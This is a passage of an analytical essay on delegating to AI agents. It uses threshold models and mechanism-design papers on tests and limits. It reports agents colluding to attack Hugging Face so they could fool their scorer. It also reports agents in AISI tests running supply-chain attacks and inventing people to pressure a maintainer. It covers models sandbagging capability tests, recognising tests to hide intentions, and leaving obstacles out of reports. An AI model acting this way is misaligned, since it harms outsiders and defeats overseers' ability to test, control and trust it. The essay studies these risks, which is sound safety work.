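These thresholds are based on a best case in which the AI is honest about the trait and the trait happens to identify patients who need treatment. If the trait had nothing to do with the illness, a helpful AI would have nothing useful to report, while a hostile one could still lie. So the hospital should probably be more cautious than the thresholds imply, unless it has reason to think the trait is informative.

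Caution sacrifices less potential benefit for some groups of patients than for others. Fudenberg and Liang imagine one group in which 65% need treatment and another in which 52% do. Without AI, the hospital would treat everyone in both groups, so the AI is useful mainly for finding patients who should not be treated. In the first group, the hospital can restrict the AI to a trait that separates 30% of the patients from the rest. This lowers the hospital's best case only from 0.65 to 0.60 and raises its worst case from −0.35 to 0. In the second group, it could safely separate only 4%, and its best case would fall from 0.52 to 0.08. The hospital should therefore start restricting the AI in groups where its own records already provide most of the information it needs.

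The hospital can do better still if it knows how much a trait could reveal. For example, some heartbeat patterns might prove that a patient needs treatment, while none proves that a patient doesn't. Then even the patients a hostile AI picks out have some chance of needing treatment, which reduces the harm. If 30% of patients need treatment, a hospital that can choose traits of this kind should keep using the AI until the chance of hostility reaches about 71%. But the benefit is tiny when hostility is likely. At a 60% chance, it is less than 0.01 per patient.

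This attitude is stricter than that of Alice, who was right to delegate to Bob even though she thought he was nearly 80% likely to be biased. A hostile AI does more harm than a biased Bob, because it picks exactly the wrong patients, whereas he wanted to open the box a little too much or too little. The examples in the previous section, such as the purchasing agent that obeyed a supplier's web page, are much more like Bob. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AI to later work, so their thresholds would be too strict for a system that is merely careless.

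The safeguard is attractive because it doesn't depend on the AI behaving well, but it requires the hospital to have reliable records and the AI to only give advice. An AI agent that acts directly doesn't need to persuade anyone, so an employer would have to limit what it can do as well as what it knows. Keeping the group small also limits the damage only if no single mistake causes a very large loss. If treating one patient wrongly could mean a loss of 1,000, the hospital could lose a great deal even if the group made up only 1% of its patients.

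### What small delegations can teach

Alice and the hospital each made their decision only once. If Alice will face many boxes, she may have a reason to delegate some to Bob even though she expects to lose a little, because she will learn about his capability and cooperativeness.

Suppose Alice puts the chance that Bob is unbiased at 10%, below the 20% she would need to delegate a single box. If he is biased, he has the same bias every time. She then loses about 0.04 on average for each box she delegates, or 1.25 over a trial of 30 boxes. In that trial, an unbiased Bob opens about 20 boxes, an eager one opens all 30, and a reluctant one opens about 10, so Alice can usually tell which kind of Bob she has. If he turns out to be unbiased, she gains 0.33 on every later box, which makes the trial worthwhile if she has at least 38 more boxes to come.

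The trial is worthwhile because Alice can stop. If Bob is biased, she takes the decision back and loses nothing more. If he is unbiased, she keeps the benefit for as long as there are boxes. A small delegation therefore provides information as well as getting a job done, but the trial would be a waste if she had to commit to Bob in advance.

Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chooses between deciding for herself and delegating. They used a standard method that favours whichever choice has had the best payoffs so far but keeps trying the one it has tested less. The method settled on the right choice as long as the payoffs didn't vary too much. They found this unsurprising because each choice in their examples had a fixed average payoff that the principal could learn. They also warned that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

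Trials may not reveal a rare but ruinous error. Suppose one box in a thousand would bankrupt Alice, and only a biased Bob would open it. There is a 97% chance that her 30 trial boxes won't include one, and then she learns almost nothing about the danger. If they do include one, a biased Bob would reveal his bias only by bankrupting her. She would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in a thousand tasks, and any of those tasks could ruin her. An agent hiding its type would also behave well in the trials and wait for a more valuable opportunity to misbehave.

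For decisions like this, Alice can still compare expected payoffs, but she needs to get the probabilities from somewhere else. She might inspect how the agent works, or watch it in a simulation where a mistake does no harm. If she has no good evidence, the size of the possible loss is a reason not to delegate.

Whether an error is reversible also depends on whether we consider the patient or the hospital. A patient can't undo an unnecessary heart operation, but the hospital can stop operating on others once it sees the results, and if it began with a small group, it will have harmed few people. Fudenberg and Liang don't study repeated decisions, but the rare traits they describe would suit a hospital that wanted to learn this way. It could reveal one such trait, follow up the patients it treated, and widen the AI's role only if they had benefited.

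A series of small delegations may also be harder to reverse than any one of them. A company can hand over its invoices, then its purchasing, then its hiring, and each time still be able to take the task back. If it lays off the staff who used to do the work, after a few years it may be unable to take back any of them. Christiano's worry about a hundred billion AI workers is an extreme version of this. A company that relies on being able to change its mind has to keep enough people who can still do the job, and should count their wages as part of the cost of delegating.

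## Do losses grow faster than gains as agents become more capable?

Alice and the hospital limited their possible losses by delegating a little at a time or by revealing only a rare trait. This caution also limits what a principal can gain. A company that wants an AI system to run its purchasing has to give it access to suppliers and money, and a more capable system can use these to help or harm the company more. Hanson expects the harm to grow no faster than the benefit. If he is wrong, principals will need more confidence in their agents as the agents become more capable.

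A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that delegating gains the principal *G* if the agent is cooperative and loses her *L* if it is not, and let *p* be the chance that it is cooperative. Delegating is better than doing nothing when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, and so *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If gains and losses both grow in proportion to capability, the chance of cooperation needed to justify delegating doesn't change. Suppose an agent of capability *c* gains the principal *c* if it cooperates and loses her *c*/10 if it doesn't. She then needs about a 9% chance of cooperation whether *c* is 1 or 100. But if the loss is *c*²/10, the threshold is *c*/(10 + *c*), which approaches 100% as *c* grows.

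| Capability (*c*) | Gain if cooperative | Loss if not (*c*²/10) | Chance of cooperation needed | Expected result at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 8 |
| 45 | 45 | 202.5 | 82% | 20.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% | −10 |

A principal who is 90% sure that her agents are cooperative does best with an agent of capability 45, and she is better off with no agent than with one above 90. With the proportional loss, she would expect a net gain of 89 from an agent of capability 100 and would always want a more capable one. So people who think losses grow faster than gains could still favour using AI agents, but ones less capable than the best available.

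The chance of cooperation may also change as agents improve. With the squared loss, delegation is worthwhile only if the odds of cooperation are better than *c* to 10, so the required odds double whenever capability doubles. A developer would just meet this requirement by roughly halving the rate of misconduct with each doubling of capability.

### Why gains and losses might grow at different rates

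The task often limits how much a principal can gain from a more capable agent. Once an agent pays a company's invoices correctly and on time, it can't do the job much better. But the harm it could do depends on the accounts and systems it can reach. Darapaneni and colleagues treat each part of an agent's authority, such as its access to data and tools, as a dial. Turning up the dial for actions lets the agent do more without review, which saves the principal time but means more actions can go wrong. Companies will probably turn it up as agents improve, because reviewing an agent that is nearly always right looks like a waste of time.

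Capability can reduce losses too. The purchasing agent that obeyed a supplier's web page did harm because it was gullible, and a more capable agent might have recognised the trick. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, Astra resists planted instructions much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold model leaves this effect out because its cooperative agents never make mistakes. In work where incompetence causes most of the losses, a principal should want the most capable agent she can get.

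A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose losing 50 would bankrupt it, and it is considering an agent of capability 100 that could destroy 1,000. The company's own threshold is then 50/150, or 33%. Other people would bear the remaining 950 of the loss, and if the company counted their losses as its own, its threshold would be 91% again. Delegating can therefore be a good bet for the company even when the expected losses to everyone together far exceed the expected gains.

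### What the theory covers

Carlier and Davidson may have found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent because economists who study gaps in rationality usually focus on firms that exploit their customers' mistakes. In those models, the more capable party writes the contract.

A classical result gives Hanson some support. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to organisations, cites the economist Wouter Dessein's 2002 finding that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In a simple version of the problem, a shopkeeper orders stock without knowing next month's demand, and her loss is the square of the error. If she orders the stock herself, she loses 100 on average. If she delegates to an agent who knows the demand exactly but always orders 6 too many, she loses 36. If the agent has the same bias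 but can remove only half of her uncertainty, she loses 50 + 36 = 86. For a given bias, she is better off with the agent who knows more. But if the bias were 12, she would lose at least 144 however much the agent knew, so she would do better to order the stock herself.

In this example, the agent becomes better informed, but its bias stays the same and it gains no new options. It picks a quantity, as the shopkeeper would have done. The result therefore counters the fear that knowledge alone makes an agent dangerous, but it doesn't apply to an agent that could also steal from the till.

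*Behavioural feasible set* also draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (which goes to whoever controls the information). A manager who approves every recommendation because she can't assess any of them keeps the right to decide but has little control. This matters for the size of the loss, since Alice's trial of Bob was worthwhile only because she could stop it. Classical theories assume that an organisation can always revise what it has delegated, but an AI system that chooses which options its principal sees might affect whether she ever thinks of doing so.

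*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) makes the agent's capability a variable, which most earlier models did not. An agent scores 1 if it always makes the best response to what the others do, judged by its own aims. On a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, an agent whose response falls 0.1 short of the best scores 0.9. The paper also discusses measuring capability by the number of options an agent has, but having fewer options can be an advantage, for example when a player commits to a course to make an opponent back down.

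Under this definition, an agent with goals opposite to its principal's would do more harm as its score rose, until it was choosing the worst option in the game. Raising the score doesn't add options that nobody had listed, so the model can't settle the main point in dispute.

### Child rulers and their advisers

Hanson's child monarch is imaginary, but some real ones were deposed by their own officials. Edward V of England was twelve when he came to the throne in 1483. Within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, had taken the crown, and Edward disappeared, probably murdered. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief minister deposed the ten-year-old King Athitayawong after 36 days.

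These stories alone prove little, because people remember the reigns that ended in disaster, and advisers have overthrown plenty of adults too. Comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones would be more useful. If the rates were similar, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser would seem to matter less than the adviser's opportunities. But chancellors who served children were no cleverer than those who served adults, so even this comparison would not show what happens when agents become more capable.

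Guards are a closer match for the threshold model because their strength both protects and threatens. Rome's Praetorian Guard killed several of the emperors it protected, and later emperors kept it anyway, presumably because an emperor without guards was in even more danger. The most the guard could save or take was the emperor's life, so a stronger guard did not obviously require more trust. In contrast, an AI system that saves a company some clerical work might be able to destroy its records, which would be a much larger loss than the gain.

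Averages can also mislead if one failure can undo many successes. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of betraying its principal, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The other agents still produce their gains, so this alone is no reason to avoid delegation, but it becomes a reason if a single agent can ruin everybody or persuade other agents to join it.

### The incidents of July 2026

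In July 2026, AI agents persuaded one another to join an attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given many of the agents impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

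Working together, the agents reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The possible loss therefore depends on how many agents can work together as well as on how capable each one is, and it may grow faster than the number of agents.

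The agents' failures were also correlated. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% soon took part, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. A principal who assumes that her agents will misbehave independently would badly underestimate the chance of hundreds doing so at once. But the 90% figure does not describe agents in general, because the 700 attackers were a small percentage of the agents OpenAI launched, and many of those on the board had found it while looking for a way to cheat. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators still called the attack a major warning shot.

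Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

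Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. This mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

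Neither incident gives a good estimate of *L*. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. A history of small losses could mean that agents can't do much harm, or that a few maintainers were paying attention. In both incidents the targets were outsiders who had delegated nothing, so the principal's losses would understate the harm.

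### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI later compared three OpenAI models in simulated versions of such a test, counting how often each completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

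Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that more capable models are less cooperative. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that the filters AISI had switched off would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Most of the scenarios also began partway through a long task, with a summary of the earlier work. Such summaries are common in long tasks, but they had played a part in the July incident, so the scenarios were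 more likely than average to cause trouble.

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. Astra's flagged actions included using a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. Despite its lower total, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

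The threshold model can put both sets of results on one scale. Suppose each task without misconduct is worth 1 to the principal, and each flag or completed attack marks one bad task. The last column of the table shows the average loss per bad task that would cancel the gains from all the other tasks.

| Test | Model | Tasks with misconduct | Cost per bad task that wipes out the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
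| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13% | about 740 |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 0.06% | about 1,590 |
| AISI's simulated attack scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | about 15 |
| AISI's simulated attack scenarios | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | about 2.4 |

The type of work matters much more here than the choice of model. On the coding tasks, Astra is the better choice unless a bad task does more than twice as much harm with Astra as with Sol, relative to the value of a good task. In AISI's scenarios, Astra is worse even if a bad task does equal harm with either model.

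Most principals would have a mixture of work. If more than about 0.3% of a company's tasks resembled AISI's scenarios, Astra would misbehave more often than Sol overall. At 1%, the rates would be about 0.35% for Astra and 0.20% for Sol. With the filters on, the share would probably have to be larger for Astra to be the worse choice. No one knows the actual share. AISI built 100 varied scenarios for its *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) to see how often models attack unrelated parties, but they don't measure how often a company's ordinary work leads to such a situation.

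OpenAI's comparison only ranks two of its own products and does not estimate the total risk from either. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so Astra's lower count might partly reflect misconduct that the monitor missed. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a blog post on Astra's safety report, rejects any general claim about alignment that relies on counts from everyday tasks. That is too dismissive if the principal's work consists of everyday tasks. But the critics are right that such counts are weak evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, where a squared loss would show up.

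GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to become harder. In the threshold model, his argument depends on how fast losses grow relative to gains. If they grow in proportion, the degree of trust that was enough to delegate safely to the last model is also enough for a better one. With the squared loss, the same degree of trust becomes less adequate with each more capable model.

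### Capability and exposure

Astra can also do more damage than Sol when it misbehaves. AISI asked both models, with their safeguards off, to take over a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders and lacked some common protections, so the results don't show that the models could break into any well-defended company.

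The same skill would help a company find the holes in its own network before a criminal did. AISI measured what the models could do, but not how much they would benefit an honest user or harm a victim. Its test shows that *G* and *L* have probably both risen since Sol, but not which has risen more.

Sol's weakness also makes the 6.3% harder to interpret. AISI counted only completed attacks, not failed attempts, so part of the gap between Sol and Astra may be a gap in skill. A principal who only wants to estimate her losses can ignore failed attempts, because they usually do less damage. But if she expects Sol's successor to be as well behaved as Sol, she needs to know whether Sol chose not to attack or tried and failed.

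In real use, people tend to give more capable agents longer tasks, run more of them and check them less, so incidents could increase even if the agents' behaviour in any given situation stayed the same. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer ones improved. Its simulated comparison avoids most of these differences in exposure because the models faced the same kind of test, but Astra and Sol differ in training as well as capability. A better study would compare several models of different capability on the same ordinary jobs, with the same access and the usual safeguards on. It would also record the value of the work, which none of these tests did.

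Principals can limit the loss an agent could cause by restricting its access. If restrictions keep the loss from an agent of capability 100 down to 20 without reducing the gain, the principal needs to be only 17% sure of the agent's cooperation, instead of 91%. But the restrictions have to keep working as the agent improves. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI warns that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable with more capable models. If the agent could get around enough of the restrictions to cause a loss of 200, the principal would need to be 67% sure of its cooperation.

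## Can tests reveal how capable and cooperative an agent is?

A test is the obvious way for a principal to become 67% or 91% sure of an agent's cooperation, if that is how sure she has to be. Herrmann and colleagues work out when she should delegate to an agent whose type she doesn't know, but the agent in their analysis does nothing to influence her beliefs. An AI system that takes a test may influence them a great deal. If it can work out what she will do with the result, it may have a reason to perform as a different type of system would.

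In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how a principal should design tests and permissions for an AI agent whose capability and cooperativeness are uncertain. In their model, an agent's type combines its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain, and the principal is uncertain about all three. She announces how she will respond to each test result. The agent then takes the test and acts under the rewards and limits set for its result.

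### What a test can prove

Bergemann and colleagues assume that a more capable AI agent can pass every test that a less capable one can, and can also choose to fail. Researchers call failing on purpose sandbagging. Under this assumption, a pass proves that an agent has at least a certain ability, since it can't pass a test beyond its ability, but a failure proves very little because it may be deliberate.

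An agent cannot prove its preferences in this way, because one that intends to steal can do anything in a test that an honest agent would do. The principal can learn about cooperativeness only indirectly, by giving agents with different preferences a reason to behave differently. For Bergemann and colleagues, such tests include interviews, requests for approval, a track record from a trial period and behaviour during training.

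A good scheme has to make it worthwhile for an agent to be both honest and obedient. Suppose a system deliberately fails a hacking test, gets access to a company's network because it looks harmless, and then breaks into the payroll. A principal who checked only whether honest systems would obey, or only whether obedient systems would report honestly, would miss this plan, because it combines a lie with later disobedience. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the principal need only consider schemes in which an agent does best to reveal its type and then follow her recommendation, because she could achieve nothing more with a more elaborate exchange of messages. Even the best of these schemes may leave her with large losses.

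### Why an abler agent might fail on purpose

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. Each job needs between $0 and $1 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent knows how much. The company's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and what the job needs. The agent wants to overspend by a fixed amount, called its bias. Its capability is the largest order it can place. The company can set a spending limit.

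If the company knows the agent's bias, and capability doesn't complicate the choice, the best limit is 1 minus the bias. For example, with a bias of 0.3 and a limit of 0.7, the agent spends up to the limit on every job that needs more than 0.4. Those jobs need 0.7 on average, so 0.7 is the best single amount to spend on each.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to be one of two types. The weaker type has a capability of 0.9 and a bias of 0.1, so its ideal limit is 0.9. The stronger type has a capability of 1.0 and a bias of 0.3, so its ideal limit is 0.7. If the company tests for capability and sets limits accordingly, the stronger agent will deliberately fail the hardest part of the test to get the looser limit meant for the weaker one.

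The company can remove the temptation only by giving the abler agent a limit at least as high as the weaker one's. Since it would like the opposite, the best it can do is to give both the same limit. That limit is 1 minus the square root of their average squared bias:

1 − √((0.1² + 0.3²)/2) = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78.

The table gives the company's expected loss per job, multiplied by 1,000.

| Policy | Weaker agent | Abler agent | Average |
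|---|---|---|---|
| No spending limit | 8.7 | 72.0 | 40.3 |
| Limits of 0.9 and 0.7, abler agent sandbags | 8.7 | 63.3 | 36.0 |
| Common limit of 0.78 | 10.8 | 55.6 | 33.2 |
| Limits of 0.9 and 0.7, company knows each type | 8.7 | 54.0 | 31.3 |

The common limit is a little too tight for the weaker agent and a little too loose for the more capable one, but it is better than limits that depend on a test the more capable agent will fail on purpose. Any sensible limit provides most of the improvement over having no limit, and knowing the agent's type would add only another 1.9.

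The outcome changes if the two agents swap biases. The abler one then has a bias of 0.1 and an ideal limit of 0.9, while the weaker one has a bias of 0.3 and an ideal limit of 0.7. The abler agent has no reason to fail the test, because failing would get it a tighter limit. The weaker agent would like the looser limit but can't pass the test. The company's average loss is 31.3, the same as if it had known each agent's type from the start.

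Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. Testing works as well as full knowledge when more capable agents are less biased, but no better than a common limit when they are more biased. A slight rise in bias with capability can still be harmless. If one agent has a capability of 0.6 and a bias of 0.1, and another has a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.2, the company is happy to let each do all it can, so a common limit of 0.8 leaves it no worse off.

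The relation between capability and bias may also change direction as capability rises. Suppose an agent could have a capability of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, each equally likely, with biases of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The company should then give the first two types the same limit of 0.78 and raise it to 0.9 for an agent that proves it has the highest capability. Only the most capable type can provide that proof, and its bias is low, so the test is useful only at the top of the range.

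### Whether abler agents are better behaved

A developer therefore has to know whether bias rises or falls with ability before it can decide how to use its capability tests. AI companies already tie safety requirements to capability. Anthropic's 2024 policy, which Bergemann and colleagues quote, required stricter demonstrations of safety from more capable models. That is a sensible response to danger, but a model that expects stricter treatment after a high score has a reason to score low. In 2024 experiments that Bergemann and colleagues cite, models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to removal of the tested ability. These experiments show that models can respond to the incentive when someone tells them about it, but not how often they infer it for themselves.

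There is little evidence on how bias changes with ability. Bergemann and colleagues mention that more capable systems might converge on human values or diverge from them, but offer no evidence for either. Among the few direct comparisons, GPT-6 Astra did better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tasks but worse in AISI's attack scenarios.

If both results are right, whether the more capable model behaves better depends on the type of work. A developer could then use capability scores to decide how much freedom a system gets in ordinary coding, where the more capable model seems better behaved, and set the same limit for all systems in security work. But two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

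The comparison also differs from the theory's, because OpenAI already knows a good deal about Astra and Sol, whereas the theory's principal has a single new system and doesn't know which of several types it is. She needs to know whether a system that is more capable than it looks is also likely to be more biased. It might be, because a cooperative system would rarely hide an ability. Systems that do hide one are therefore likely to have aims their developer would not approve of. Improvement from one generation of models to the next would not rule this out.

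### Better training and better understanding

Bergemann and colleagues also examine an agent that can place any order, so that only its bias is unknown. Every type can now imitate every other, and capability tests reveal nothing. Offering the agent a menu of limits doesn't help either, because a more biased agent always wants a looser limit and the company wants to give it a tighter one. As long as no possible bias is too large, a single limit is at least as good as any menu. If the average bias is *m* and its variance is *v*, the best limit is

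1 − √(*m*² + *v*).

Uncertainty about the bias lowers the best limit, as bias itself does. If the company is certain that the bias is 0.2, the best limit is 0.8. If the bias is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, the average is still 0.2 but the variance is 0.01, so the best limit falls to 0.78.

Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean low variance, because looking inside a model or studying its behaviour should narrow the range of biases it could have. They find that alignment and interpretability each raise the value of the other. The table again gives the company's expected loss multiplied by 1,000.

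| Average bias | Bias may be 0.1 higher or lower | Bias is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.2 | 29.3 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 8.7 |

Being certain of the agent's bias saves the company about 4 when the average bias is 0.2 and about 7 when it is 0.1. A better-aligned agent gets more freedom, so the company has more to lose from misjudging it. Reducing the average bias from 0.2 to 0.1 also saves more when the company is certain of the bias (about 21) than when it isn't (about 18).

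By this measure, though, being certain of an agent's bias can leave the company worse off. The expected loss is 65.3 if the bias is certain to be 0.35, but only 62.2 if it is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55, because the limit restrains the worse agent while the better one makes good use of its freedom. Certainty increases the loss here because the comparison is between two ways of training an agent, one of which always produces the same mediocre bias. By contrast, finding out which bias a particular agent has can never hurt the company, because it is free to ignore what it finds.

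If the company could inspect its agent and learn whether the bias was 0.1 or 0.3, its average loss would fall from 33.2 to 31.3. If the possible biases were 0 and 0.2, inspection would reduce the loss only from 15.4 to 14.7. Better average alignment makes inspection less valuable in this example, whereas Bergemann and colleagues find that it makes certainty more valuable. Their result therefore supports predictable training methods more than it supports inspecting models after training.

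Training that lowers an agent's average bias may also make the bias harder to predict, so a developer may have to choose between low bias and predictability. In an example that Bergemann and colleagues plot, a developer that gives its agent complete freedom does best with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. A developer that can limit the agent should accept a standard deviation of about 0.20 to bring the average down to about 0.28, because the limit will contain the worst cases. This is reasonable only if the limit holds, and limits can fail, as when agents that started out in supposed isolation went on to attack Hugging Face.

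### Tests that an agent can't tell from real work

The company could at least limit what its agent spent, but Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider a principal who can't restrict or punish an agent and can only decide whether to deploy it. If a misaligned agent knows when it is being tested, the test is worthless, because the agent will behave well until the principal deploys it and then do as it likes.

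Chen and colleagues propose to keep the agent from knowing whether a task is a test. The principal runs simulated tasks that look just like the real one and erases the agent's memory after each, so the agent has to treat every task as one that might be real. This would be impossible with an employee, but a developer can reset an AI system or run many copies of it.

Suppose a good action gains the principal 1 and a bad one costs her 1. A misaligned agent has the opposite preferences, gaining 1 from the bad action and losing 1 from the good one. Both get 0 if she doesn't deploy it. She runs *N* tests and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. If it always behaves badly, she never deploys it, and if it always behaves well, it loses 1 once deployed. It does best to mix the two, behaving well with some probability *p*. It then passes every test with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>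 and expects to gain

*p*<sup>*N*</sup>(1 − 2*p*),

which is highest when *p* = *N*/(2(*N* + 1)).

| Number of tests | Chance of good behaviour in each | Chance of passing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

More tests make a misaligned agent behave a little better in each task, since each is less likely to be the real one. But the agent also has to pass more tests, and this always outweighs its better behavior, so it is less likely to pass them all. With ten tests, the principal almost never deploys a misaligned agent. This doesn't work if the agent remembers its tests and knows how many there will be, because it would behave well in all ten and misbehave afterwards.

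The same uncertainty can make an agent behave better after deployment. Suppose a misaligned agent gains 4 from the bad action and still loses 1 from the good one. It would accept deployment even if it had to behave well 80% of the time. If the principal gains 2 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one, using such an agent would gain her 1.4 on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1). She can get close to this by running many tests and promising to deploy any agent that behaves well in slightly less than 80% of them.

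However, the principal's promise not to deploy an agent that falls short in the tests has to be binding. She would still profit from an agent that behaved well only half the time, so after the tests she would be tempted to break her promise. A misaligned agent that foresees this will behave worse, until it is worth nothing to her. Screening out misaligned agents works without a binding promise, because she would not want to deploy an agent that had failed.

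Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that keeps its memory but doesn't know how many tests there will be. Testing such an agent works almost as well if the principal can commit to choosing the number at random, which means that she must sometimes deploy an agent she has barely tested. If she can't commit, the tests give her no advantage over acting on her original opinion of the agent, because it knows that the last possible task must be real and will misbehave on it.

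### Models that recognise tests

How much tests reveal about an agent depends on how well it can distinguish them from real work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that an agent that can tell a simulation from real work may hide its intentions until its principal deploys it.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use well above chance. OpenAI found that GPT-5 often reasoned explicitly about the purpose of tests. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 5 can distinguish tests from real use when asked, although in more realistic tests it rarely mentions believing that it is being tested. Anthropic also reported that a version of a model related to Mythos 5 became more aware of its grader during training.

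The finding about Opus 5 is a problem for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, its silence is poor evidence that it took the test for real work. Recognition can also distort results in either direction. A model with a goal of being deployed may behave better in a test, while one that treats its target as simulated may attack it because nobody would get hurt. Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation, and AISI's results for it are hard to correct because the distortion could go either way.

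None of these findings shows that models recognise every test, and Chen and colleagues prove that a principal can screen out nearly all misaligned agents even if the agents get clues about whether a task is real. She has to run enough tests, and every clue an agent might see in real use must also sometimes appear in a test. Suppose only 1% of tests look real to a misaligned agent, and it misbehaves only in half of those. Each test then has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, and 600 tests will do so with 95% probability. If no test ever looks real to the agent, no number of tests will expose it.

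Developers should therefore find out how often a model mistakes a test for real work, which an average recognition score doesn't measure. Tests can still catch an agent that recognises 99% of them if it misbehaves in the rest, but they may miss one that recognises only 60% if it misbehaves only when it sees something no test can reproduce, such as an event that happened after the test was built. Building simulations from a company's own tasks, as OpenAI did for its comparison of Astra and Sol, should make tests harder to distinguish from real work, but a copy of last month's work may lack signs of more recent events.

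Training can teach a system to behave differently in tests even if the system understands nothing about its situation. Developers retrain or remove systems that they catch misbehaving, but misbehaviour that they miss survives. Repeated rounds of training may therefore favour systems that misbehave only where supervision is weak. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that training meant to remove a hidden bad behaviour could instead teach a model when to hide it. But the researchers had planted that behaviour, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would create it.

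### Confidence reports and reputation

Principals often skip the test and ask an agent whether it can do a job. This invites the opposite deception, because an agent can claim an ability it lacks. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who deals repeatedly with an AI agent without knowing how honest or able it is. The agent knows its chance of success at each task and reports high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task for a fee or does it herself.

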